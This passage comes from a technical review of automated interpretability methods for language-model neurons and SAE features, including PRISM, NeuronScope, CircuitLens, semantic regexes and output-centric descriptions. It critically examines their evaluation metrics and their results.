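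The polysemanticity score measures how different the five descriptions are. With sᵢ for the embedding vector of description i, it is the average over all ten pairs of

cos(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (|sᵢ| · |sⱼ|)

A low score means that the descriptions differ and the feature is more polysemantic, despite the score's name. To measure accuracy, the researchers have Gemini write ten texts from each description, then compute an AUROC for how well the feature's mean activation separates these texts from 1,000 random ones. Like FADE's clarity metric, this test can fail to detect that a description is too narrow.

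The researchers tested about 60 units in each of four models, split evenly among an early, a middle and a late layer. The table compares the AUROC of PRISM's descriptions with that of the best method that writes only one description per unit.

| Units | Best single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 (Transluce, a research group) | 0.52 | 0.71 |
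| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 (a method that also uses effects on the output) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates PRISM's performance, because the same test both picks the best description and scores it. In its appendix, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a check that gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions belonging to other neurons. These averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five still scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's single explanations. PRISM's best descriptions score 0.85, well above 0.65, so they do carry information about their neurons, but its average description is no better than OpenAI's.

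It is also unclear how much the grouping contributed. With a single group, PRISM scored 0.75 on the same neurons. With three, five and ten groups, the best description's score rose to 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88, while the average fell to 0.69, 0.65 and 0.61. Kopf and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, in which more groups isolate finer patterns but also break up coherent ones. Some of the rise must come from having more chances to score well. Picking the best of five wrong descriptions added 0.13 to their average, more than the 0.10 PRISM gained by going from one group to five. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, since PRISM started at 0.75 and had less room to rise. A good control would split the same 1,000 excerpts into five groups at random and describe each group.

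The results on SAE features were poor. For 71% of those in GPT-2 Small and 62% of those in Gemma 2, the texts Gemini wrote from even the best description did not activate the feature more, on average, than random text. Kopf and colleagues see this as further reason to doubt that SAEs improve interpretability. But the procedure suits units that are active on much of the text, as neurons tend to be. If an SAE feature fires in one excerpt in a thousand, it is inactive in nine-tenths of the top 1% of excerpts. K-means still divides that sample into five groups, and Gemini still has to describe each one.

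Seven people from outside the project described the same groups for eight features and rated how similar their own descriptions were. Their ratings broadly followed PRISM's polysemanticity scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the two values were 0.40 and 0.38. Because the participants worked from PRISM's groups, the study confirms that the groups look different to people, but it can't show that the feature responds to each group for a different reason.

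This gap seems to matter for one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small. One of its descriptions is "A person's name containing 'ib'", which scored 0.89. Another combines International Business Machines (IBM) with cystic fibrosis and scored 0.99. IBM and fibrosis have little in common except the letters "ib", so the feature probably responds to those letters, and the grouping separated people's names from companies and diseases. PRISM prompted Gemini not to quote any words from the texts and to look for "overarching concepts" instead, which made the shared letters harder to report.

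The paper's leading example may have a similar problem. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns, each with an AUROC of at least 0.98. These could be three separate triggers, or the article might account for all three, since texts about time and personal experience often contain phrases like "a week" and "a great day". Rewriting the texts without "a" or "an" would show which.

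### NeuronScope: splitting the explanation

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o first drafts long explanations from strongly activating excerpts, keeping every plausible cue. It then splits the drafts into separate conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions, and the condition nearest the centre of each group represents it. GPT-4o then rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

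They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five groups of conditions on average, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had between two and three. Adding the rewriting step to the pipeline raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. This improvement is unsurprising because the step selects for the simulation score. The figures also don't show whether several explanations predict a neuron's activations better than one.

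The rewriting prompt gives GPT-4o the earlier explanations and their scores. It includes no texts, so GPT-4o has no information about which ones an explanation got wrong. *SAGE* (2025), a related agent for SAE features, instead tests and revises several candidate explanations by repeatedly querying the SAE.

NeuronScope groups sentences, so the number of groups partly depends on how GPT-4o phrased its drafts. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one draft described calculation contexts, with trigger words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final explanations covers calculation. Three of them involve the "#" sign or the start of a comment, which are the same thing in Python. One of these three also includes empty double curly brackets. The pipeline appears to mark active tokens with such brackets, so this explanation may describe the marking instead of the original text.

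One pattern can also appear as several. Transluce's method described another neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave three explanations for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. These are nested descriptions of one pattern, from literal to abstract. At most one is at the right level, but Liu and colleagues count them as three meanings.

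### CircuitLens: grouping by cause

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, CircuitLens, groups texts by what made the feature fire. It works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer's feed-forward network does to its input. This makes it fairly simple to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. In its basic form, the contribution of feature j to feature i at token t is

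fⱼ(t) · (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where fⱼ(t) is the activation of the earlier feature, dⱼ is its decoder direction and eᵢ is the encoder vector of the later feature. The first factor depends on the text, while the second is fixed by the weights. A similar calculation for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, shows how much each earlier token contributed.

The team samples 100 activating texts per feature across its activation range and masks all tokens except those that activated the feature or contributed strongly through attention. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fired on such varied words that the activations alone revealed no general pattern. After masking, the remaining words included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which made it clear that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. An explainer could easily miss this pattern because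 it is neither a particular word nor a topic.

For the grouping, each text gets a set S of the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most, leaving out any that appear in too few texts. The similarity of texts A and B is the share of their combined causes that they have in common:

J(A, B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

Suppose that the "refund" feature has the causes below in three invented sentences.

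| | Sentence | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The shop gave me a refund." | the word "refund", returned goods, receiving money |
| B | "The shop's refund desk opens at nine." | the word "refund", parts of a shop, opening hours |
| C | "The shop reimbursed me in full." | returned goods, receiving money |

A and B share only one of five causes, so J is 0.2, although a text embedding would probably place them close together because both mention a shop and a refund. A and C share two of three causes, so J is 0.67. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, links texts whose similarity passes a threshold (about 0.3 at the team's usual setting), so it would link A to C but not to B. Grouping by cause can also avoid splitting one pattern into several. If the word "refund" is the only important cause, texts about airlines, tax and software form a single group, whereas PRISM would still make five.

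A feature in layer 21 shows the benefit. One of its groups came from anatomical texts, where the feature fired on common words such as "and" and "our", partly because of earlier features for arms and joints. A second came from medical texts with abbreviations, and a third from expressions containing dashes. A text embedding might well have merged the first two, since both are medical. Before CircuitLens, *PURE* (2024) used the same idea to split an image-model neuron that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, by clustering the circuits behind the images that activated it most strongly.

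But different causes don't always mean different concepts. "Refund" and "reimbursed" might activate the same feature through separate earlier features, and CircuitLens would then split one concept into two groups because of its wording. Something similar happened with a feature for colours. At the usual threshold, the algorithm made one group for white clothes and another for green or black containers, and left out a blue frock, white flowers and a grey mouse. A looser threshold put all of these examples in one group, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider clearer. Neuronpedia's ordinary explanation, "words describing colors or materials", was already adequate.

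The instructions to the explainer are nearly the reverse of PRISM's. The explainer must first treat the texts as raw strings, count repeated words and punctuation, and avoid "speculative semantic labels" that the literal patterns don't support. Another prompt then merges the group descriptions into one sentence of under 30 words. The result is easy to compare with ordinary explanations, but the merging again encourages generalising or leaving things out.

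Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated the merged sentences with FADE. The table shows their results averaged over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. MaxAct\* is a method from the FADE paper that shows an explainer 15 strongly activating texts. For the first row, examples were sampled from the whole range of activations in a dataset about a hundredth the size of the one MaxAct\* uses. For the second row, they were sampled from strong activations in the same large dataset as MaxAct\*.

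| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, small dataset, whole range | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens, large dataset, strong activations | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct\*, large dataset, strong activations | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the same data, CircuitLens improved clarity by 0.17 but purity by only 0.02. Purity should rise when an explanation covers patterns that a simpler one missed, so the small gain is weak evidence that the extra groups improved coverage. The gain in clarity could come from the masking or from the literal prompt, since literal descriptions score higher on clarity. No version of the experiment keeps the masking and the prompt but removes the grouping.

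### When different explanations are evidence

Text embeddings also have biases. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that they can rate stories with the same names as more alike than stories with the same plot. The models it tested include text-embedding-3-small, which NeuronScope uses. *Position* (2025), a critique of text embeddings, reports that leading models do only slightly better than comparing tokens when a text's meaning is implicit. Texts with similar embeddings may therefore share a topic, a name or some vocabulary that did not activate the feature.

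Some of PRISM's descriptions appear to be of such groups. One begins "Rope access, locations in Arkansas, educational courses, probation terms, Nigerian aid", which lists what some texts were about. K-means has no way to mark a group as noise, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups may also miss important concepts. *SPICE*, a method for image models, criticises earlier work for fixing the number in advance. NeuronScope and CircuitLens choose the number from the data and can discard outliers, but an outlier may be a rare trigger or, like the blue frock, a good example.

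More explanations also bring more false alarms. Suppose each explanation wrongly fits 5% of random texts, independently of the others. With five explanations, 23% of random texts (1 − 0.95⁵) will then fit at least one, and with ten, 40% will. An additional explanation is worth having only if it fits enough activating texts that the others miss to outweigh its false alarms. PRISM and NeuronScope score each explanation separately, so their results don't show whether the additional explanations meet this condition.

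Groups could be more useful if the explainer compared them. PRISM's explainer receives one group at a time, and the CircuitLens prompt that merges descriptions doesn't include the texts behind them. An explainer that received examples from every group together could detect that "refund" was the active token in texts about airlines, tax and software, and that the topics were incidental. If the active tokens varied but every text described someone getting money back, the same comparison would instead support an explanation based on that idea.

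## Semantic regexes: descriptions that state their level of abstraction

An explainer can correctly identify what a feature responds to and still write something as ambiguous as "refunds". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count, and Huang and colleagues note that natural-language explanations "often need their own explanations". In *Semantic Regexes* (ICLR 2026), Boggust, Ren and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity by replacing free text with a small formal language. The name comes from regular expressions (regexes), the patterns programmers use to search text. Writing a semantic regex requires choosing a level of abstraction, because every way of mentioning a word in the notation specifies one.

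### The grammar

| Component | Example | What the example matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | The word in any grammatical form, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words or phrases related in meaning, such as "red" or "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
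| Sequence | `[:lexeme color:] [:field color:]` | "colored yellow", with one part directly after the other |
| Alternation | `[:symbol and:]\|[:symbol or:]` | Either word |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:] [:field color:]? [:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

The first three are the primitives, and the others modify or combine them. The text inside a primitive can be part of a word, a whole word or a phrase.

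In one of the paper's examples, a feature fires on "cover" in sentences about journalists. A free-text method described it as verbs for covering or reporting events, often in a critical context. The semantic regex is `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`, which excludes "reported on" and omits the doubtful claim about a critical context. The feature that *SAEExplainer* traced to the word "Hates" in film titles would become `@{:context film titles:}([:symbol Hates:])`. The wrong label for that feature, third-person singular verbs, would have to be written as a field, so the two descriptions would visibly differ in their level of abstraction.

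For the invented "refund" feature, the two readings become `[:lexeme refund:]` and `[:field getting money back:]`. The first matches "The shop refunded me" but not "The shop reimbursed me in full", and the second matches both. If the feature fires only when the word and the idea occur together, the description could be `@{:context repayment:}([:lexeme refund:])`.

The crossword sentence is a harder case. The prompt defines a field as matching a phrase "and its semantic variants", so `[:field refund:]` arguably covers the bare word in a crossword, while `[:field getting money back:]` does not. Both descriptions state their level of abstraction, but what they match still depends on the wording inside the brackets.

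### How the explainer chooses a level

The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, reads a feature's ten strongest examples, each up to 32 tokens long, with marks around every token that reaches 30% of the feature's maximum activation. The prompt instructs it to look first for an exact phrase that the marked passages share, then for one phrase in several grammatical forms, then for phrases related in meaning. It must write the regex "with the fewest components that precisely describes the pattern". It then checks whether all the examples share a topic and, if they do, adds the topic as a context unless the regex already implies it.

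Together, the instructions lead to the lowest level at which one component covers all the examples. When the examples vary, the rule about components decides the level. Examples containing "refund", "reimbursed" and "repaid" need three lexemes but only one field, while examples containing "refund", "refunds" and "refunded" need three symbols but only one lexeme. When every example contains exactly "refund", one component is enough at all three levels, and the order of the steps and the word "precisely" favour the symbol.

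This rule also suits the SAE feature that covers both baked cookies and browser cookies. Describing the two topics separately takes two contexts and two lexemes, but `[:lexeme cookie:]` covers both with one component. The explainer should therefore report the shared word, whereas a method that groups texts by topic might report two meanings.

The rule depends on the examples, though. If the ten strongest examples all contain "refund" but the feature responds to the idea of a refund, the result will probably be `[:symbol refund:]`, which is too specific. A description can also be too broad. In an example from the documentation for Apple's *Semantic Regex*, the Python package released with the paper, "quick", "fast" and "quickly" activate a feature. The output is `[:field speed:]`, whereas naming the words would take two components. But a feature can respond to only some members of a category,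 like OpenAI's neuron that fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The package can sample examples at random or by quantile instead of taking the strongest, which should help with the first error. Correcting the second requires texts that don't activate the feature, and the prompt contains none.

### Accuracy compared with free text

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two free-text methods on 100 random features per layer. Token-act-pair follows OpenAI's original format and uses five examples, while max-acts follows EleutherAI's prompt and uses twenty. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. The table gives the average scores, including the four FADE measures.

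| SAE | Method | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 25,000 features | token-act-pair | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | max-acts | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| | semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | token-act-pair | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
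| | max-acts | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| | semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | token-act-pair | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| | max-acts | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| | semantic regex | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The paper concludes that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. That is fair compared with token-act-pair, which they clearly beat on clarity, but generous compared with max-acts, which has the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The paper tests statistically whether semantic regexes are worse by less than a 5% margin. They passed in five of the 18 comparisons: clarity for all three SAEs, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma SAE. They came last on purity for all three SAEs.

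The gap doesn't seem to come from sampling or a weak explainer. The online results for *Semantic Regexes* cover about 26,000 descriptions for each Gemma SAE and give nearly the same averages. When Boggust and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4o to write and score descriptions of 520 GPT-2 features, purity rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for semantic regexes, but also from 0.81 to 0.86 for max-acts.

Clarity holds up while the other scores fall, a pattern that the paper's account of the metrics associates with descriptions that are too narrow. The language may not be the cause. The explainer was given half as many examples as in max-acts, with a lower threshold for marking tokens, and both could affect how much a description covers. The scorer also had only a short definition of the notation to work from, and two of the three sample concepts in its clarity prompt don't follow the grammar (one is `[:topic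 German Language:]`). A fair test of the language would have the same explainer describe the same twenty examples once in each form.

These scores are also weak evidence about whether the chosen level of abstraction is right, because the negative examples come from other, randomly chosen features. Stating the level explicitly makes a description easier to test with paraphrases, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

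### Length and consistency

Semantic regexes are shorter, with a median of 41 characters including brackets, compared with 55 for token-act-pair and 139 for max-acts. They are also more consistent. Boggust and colleagues used each method to describe five features per layer of GPT-2, generating five descriptions of each feature from different random samples of activating text. Semantic regexes produced the same description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-act-pair and zero for max-acts.

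Part of this gain is automatic, since two long sentences seldom match word for word even when they mean the same thing. In practice, the gain helps people spot duplicate features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both fire on "Advertisement". Their free-text descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", the first describing a word and the second a kind of thing. Both features had the same semantic regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

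Disagreement between samples could also show researchers which features to test with new text. If one sample of a feature's examples produces a symbol and another produces a field, the examples don't establish the feature's level of abstraction. Free-text descriptions vary too much in wording for their differences to show this reliably.

### Complexity across layers

The notation includes the level of abstraction, so a program can count levels across a whole model. Boggust and colleagues did this for 1,000 features per layer in each SAE. From early to late layers, the average number of components rose steadily, the share of descriptions with a single primitive fell, and fields became more common while lexemes became rarer. Slides for *Semantic Regexes* give `[:lexeme run:]` as an example of a simple feature and `[:symbol born:] [:field location:] [:field date:]` as a complex one.

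The trend fits earlier work on what layers represent, but the counts are based on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, and a long explanation may only mean that the explainer struggled to cover ten unrelated examples. A field also doesn't always describe a meaning. One of the scoring prompts describes the word "of" before a capital letter as `[:symbol of:] [:field Capitalized Word:]`, though capitalisation is a matter of form. The grammar has no primitive for spelling or parts of speech, so such patterns end up in the most abstract category. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treated local syntax and named entities as surface rules when they counted semantic features.

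Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, provide a check that uses no written descriptions. They calculate how sensitive a feature's activation is to a small change in each token up to and including the one where it fires. If p(t) is token t's share of the total (squared) sensitivity, the feature's nonlocality is the entropy

H = − Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

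A feature that depends on one token scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on 32 tokens scores 5. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a detector for "Robert" scored near the bottom of the range, while a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits. The average score rose with depth but levelled off around layers 13 to 16 of 26, while the complexity of semantic regexes kept rising.

The two measures agree on the first half of the network, but they needn't agree on the rest. Nonlocality measures how much context a feature uses, so a feature for a long fixed phrase can score high without responding to an idea. A low score is possible even for a feature that fires on "refund", "reimbursed" and "repaid", which should be described with a field. Nonlocality is still somewhat related to abstraction. Lin and colleagues repeated the token-insertion test of Ma and colleagues on supposed reasoning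 features, and those with higher nonlocality reacted less to inserted tokens (rank correlations of −0.39 to −0.46). The correlation between nonlocality and robustness to paraphrase was weaker, at 0.27.

Their results also support stating the level of abstraction. When they grouped features by the similarity of their free-text descriptions, each group was almost uniform in topic but spread over most of the nonlocality scale. In their example, two features might both be described as being about beauty, although one fires on the word and the other fires when the text describes a beautiful scene.

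### The user study

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the notation. They recruited 24 AI experts at their own organisation (most of the team works at Apple) and chose 12 GPT-2 features whose semantic regexes and max-acts descriptions they had checked by hand. Each participant saw six features, three described by a semantic regex and three by a max-acts description. For each feature, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's maximum activation on the three phrases minus its maximum activation on the near miss.

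The average score was higher with semantic regexes for 9 of the 12 features. If the two formats were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only suggestive. Boggust and colleagues say they deliberately kept the study small and wanted insight into how people read descriptions rather than another measure of reliability.

The individual answers are more informative. One feature fires on forms of "expected to", and its semantic regex is `[:lexeme expect:] [:symbol to:]`. The free-text description added that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. A participant who relied on this tried to write a near miss with a sentence about someone not knowing the meaning of the phrase "expected to", but the feature fired strongly on it. Like the crossword test, this shows that the feature fires on the phrase even where nobody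 expects anything. Every participant who used the semantic regex wrote phrases that activated the feature, or did not, as intended.

Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". All participants who saw `[:field time:] [:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m.", but one who read the free-text description thought it covered any time in the evening. The semantic regex worked less well for a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. Those who read the free-text description, which mentioned "specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

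*Semantic Regexes* cites a warning from Huang and colleagues that structured languages require "specialized training". Boggust and colleagues respond that their participants coped after a short description and one example, and asked more questions about the free-text descriptions than about the regexes. That is a good answer for AI experts, many of whom probably already know regular expressions. The study doesn't test whether the explainer picks the right level of abstraction, because the researchers had already excluded inaccurate descriptions.

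### What the grammar leaves out

Some features don't fit the grammar. It has no "not", so it can't directly express "mathematics except where the algebra feature is active", the kind of exception that feature absorption produces. It also has no primitive for a feature like the one CircuitLens found, which responds to things the text has already mentioned. An explainer could put either condition into a context, since a context can contain any text, but the description would be as vague as ordinary English.

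A sequence also doesn't identify which of its parts activates the feature. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the sample answer explains in English that "the" activates between a multiplier and an amount, as in "three times the rate". The regex that follows combines a number, "times the" and an amount, so it no longer shows which word is active.

The vaguest component is the field. In the paper's examples, `[:field run:]` matches near-synonyms such as "jog", while `[:field color:]` matches members of a category. These examples leave it unclear how broadly to read `[:field refund:]`. Suppose, as in the earlier detection example, that 60 of 100 activating texts contain "refund", 30 reword it and 10 are faint. Of the 30 reworded texts, suppose half use a synonym such as "reimbursed" and half use a longer phrase such as "had my money returned". A scorer that accepts only synonyms recognises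 75 texts and gets a detection score of 0.88 if it rejects all the random texts. A scorer that also accepts the longer phrases recognises 90 and gets 0.94, even if it wrongly accepts two random texts. That difference is about as large as the one between semantic regexes and max-acts.

Boggust and colleagues defend using one model as both explainer and scorer by arguing that judging a description is easier than writing one and that the calls are independent. But the model could still interpret "field" the same way in both calls, in a way that a person or another model would not. Their GPT-4o experiment replaced the explainer and the scorer together, so it can't rule this out. A simple check would be to have several different models score the same fields.

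The definition of a field also doesn't specify whether translations count as variants. Karne found that features labelled for their content missed the same content in Serbian far more often than in an English paraphrase, so if translations do count, many fields will be too broad. A component for "this meaning, in English" would be easy to add, and Boggust and colleagues expect the semantic regex language to change as researchers learn more about features. They also suggest other structured languages for particular purposes, such as describing attention heads or separating what activates a feature from what it does to the output.

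## Explaining a feature by its effect on the output

Most of the explanations discussed so far describe the texts that activate a feature. But a language model predicts the next token, and some features matter mainly for their effect on that prediction. Suppose a feature fires on the last word of "I demanded a full", "She sent the shoes back and got her" and "The airline owes me a", and makes "refund" more likely to come next. An explainer that concentrates on the active tokens, "full", "her" and "a", may describe the feature as responding to determiners and adjectives.

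*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a research team's blog post about its own paper, describes a feature from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the words it promotes most include "day", "week" and "year". An explainer given only the activating texts described it as references to political events and milestones, while one given only the promoted words described it as time measurement. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". *automating interpretability with agents 2* lists missing such features among the common failures of EleutherAI's pipeline.

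The distinction between form and meaning therefore applies separately to the text that activates a feature and to the output the feature promotes. A feature can fire on many wordings of one idea and promote a single word, or fire on a single word and promote the vocabulary of a whole topic.

### Finding the words a feature promotes

The paper behind the blog post is by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Its first method, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's decoder direction v by W, the matrix of the model's output embeddings, to get a score (a logit) for every token:

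w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o-mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes an explanation. The mutual-information method starts from similar dot products but also gives lower scores to words that many features share.

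VocabProj ignores everything that later layers do to the feature's contribution. The second method, TokenChange, includes it by running the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value m. For each token t in the vocabulary, it averages the change in logit over all N positions:

Δ(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ logit of t at position i with the feature at m − logit of t at position i normally ]

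The explainer then reads the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. Both methods take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating texts for all the feed-forward neurons of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

Two combined versions add activating texts (MaxAct) to these methods. One gives the explainer all the raw material at once, and the other joins the three finished explanations.

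### An input test and an output test

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses an explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The feature's activation on a sentence is its maximum over the tokens. The explanation passes if the average activation is higher on the first five sentences than on the second five.

For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think that", with the feature fixed at four strengths, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers set each strength by how far it shifts the next-token probabilities, as in EleutherAI's intervention score. They generate texts the same way for two random features, and Gemini picks which of the three sets matches the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

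The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test, with the input test first. Residual features come from SAEs trained on the running sum that passes from layer to layer, and feed-forward features come from SAEs trained on what a feed-forward sublayer adds to that sum. The margins of error are about two or three percentage points.

| Material for the explanation | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
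|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts (MaxAct) | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw material | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, explanations joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

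Explanations based on activating texts (MaxAct) beat both output methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, on the input test in every setting. Results on the output test were mixed, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the output methods beat MaxAct there. Across seven settings, including three from the appendix, VocabProj beat MaxAct in four and TokenChange beat it in six, sometimes by less than the margin of error. For Llama's residual features, MaxAct beat VocabProj by more than seven points.

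Correct guesses also inflate the output scores, since guessing alone would score 33%. If Gemini recognised the right texts for some explanations and guessed for the rest, a score of 56.5% would mean that it recognised them for about 35% of the explanations, and a score of 36.9% would mean about 5%.

Combining the methods clearly helped, but it isn't certain why. On the feed-forward SAE of GPT-2, VocabProj passed the input test only 6.3% of the time, yet adding its word list to the activating texts raised the pass rate from 39.7% to 51.2%. The list is such a poor guide to activation by itself that it is unlikely to be the source of this gain. The combined explanations were also generated with a different prompt from the MaxAct explanations, which mostly came from Neuronpedia. Running the new prompt on activating texts alone would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the word list.

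An explanation's length may also affect whether it passes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation gives Gemini more chances to write at least one activating token, and one is often enough for an SAE feature. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the five neutral sentences, the explanation passes as long as the feature activates on at least one of the other five. An explanation would then pass 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵) even if each of its sentences had only a 15% chance of activating the feature.

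Like detection with random negatives, neither test checks whether an explanation is at the right level of abstraction. In the input test, Gemini is instructed to use the explanation's words as well as its concept, and to make the neutral sentences "completely unrelated", so "the word 'refund'" and "getting money back" would probably both pass. The output test doesn't check the level of abstraction because its alternatives come from random features.

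### When promoted words are broader than the activating texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma features by hand, using explanations that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the two explanations described different parts of one role, as with "election year". In the remaining 23%, they judged the promoted words more general than the activating texts, which they count as a gain in accuracy.

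This may help if the activating texts are too narrow. But, as with the mutual-information lists, a broad set of promoted words is not evidence that the feature responds to a broad idea. The published example also fits the category poorly, because the activating texts gave bird species and wildlife activities, while the promoted words gave birdwatching and ornithology, which are if anything narrower.

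Their experiment on "dead" features, which had not fired on any text in Neuronpedia's collection, gives more direct evidence about what activates a feature. For each of 1,850 such features in Gemma, they tried 150 sentences written from the output-based explanations and 1,450 random combinations of the listed tokens. They activated 62% of the residual features and 9% of the feed-forward ones at least once. Of these successes, 73% came from a single listed token placed right after the beginning-of-text marker, and only 12% came from a written sentence.

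So the lists often contained a working trigger, but it was usually a bare token rather than a sentence expressing an idea. A token with no context is an unusual input, so a feature firing on one is weak evidence of what it does in ordinary text. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some would succeed by luck, so a fair comparison would try as many random tokens.

### Explanations from the weights alone

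Researchers can use the weights to count how many features promote a coherent list of words. Liu and Deng's January 2026 study found few such lists in Llama's early layers, and it also examined Gemma 2. A feature passed the study's test if its promoted tokens had similar spelling, the top ten were close together as vectors, and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B passed, and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

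These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. If the three criteria were independent, an eighth of that layer's features would pass, and if all three always picked out the same features, half would. But the pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs.

Without seeing the flags, Llama 3 70B judged whether thousands of token lists were coherent, and its judgments agreed closely with the flags (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). A second test switched off 100 flagged features per layer and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a matched, unflagged feature in 88% to 100% of pairs. Switching off a flagged feature subtracts a vector that points towards its top token, which should lower that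 token's logit, so the useful result is that later layers did not cancel the effect.

The unflagged features may have effects that no word list would show. Liu and Deng found features that strongly influence which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. When they switched off features that concentrate a token's attention on a few targets, the median change in attention was at least 43 times as large as for matched features. "Makes the model look back at the last noun" could be a correct explanation of such a feature, even though the feature has no characteristic set of output words.

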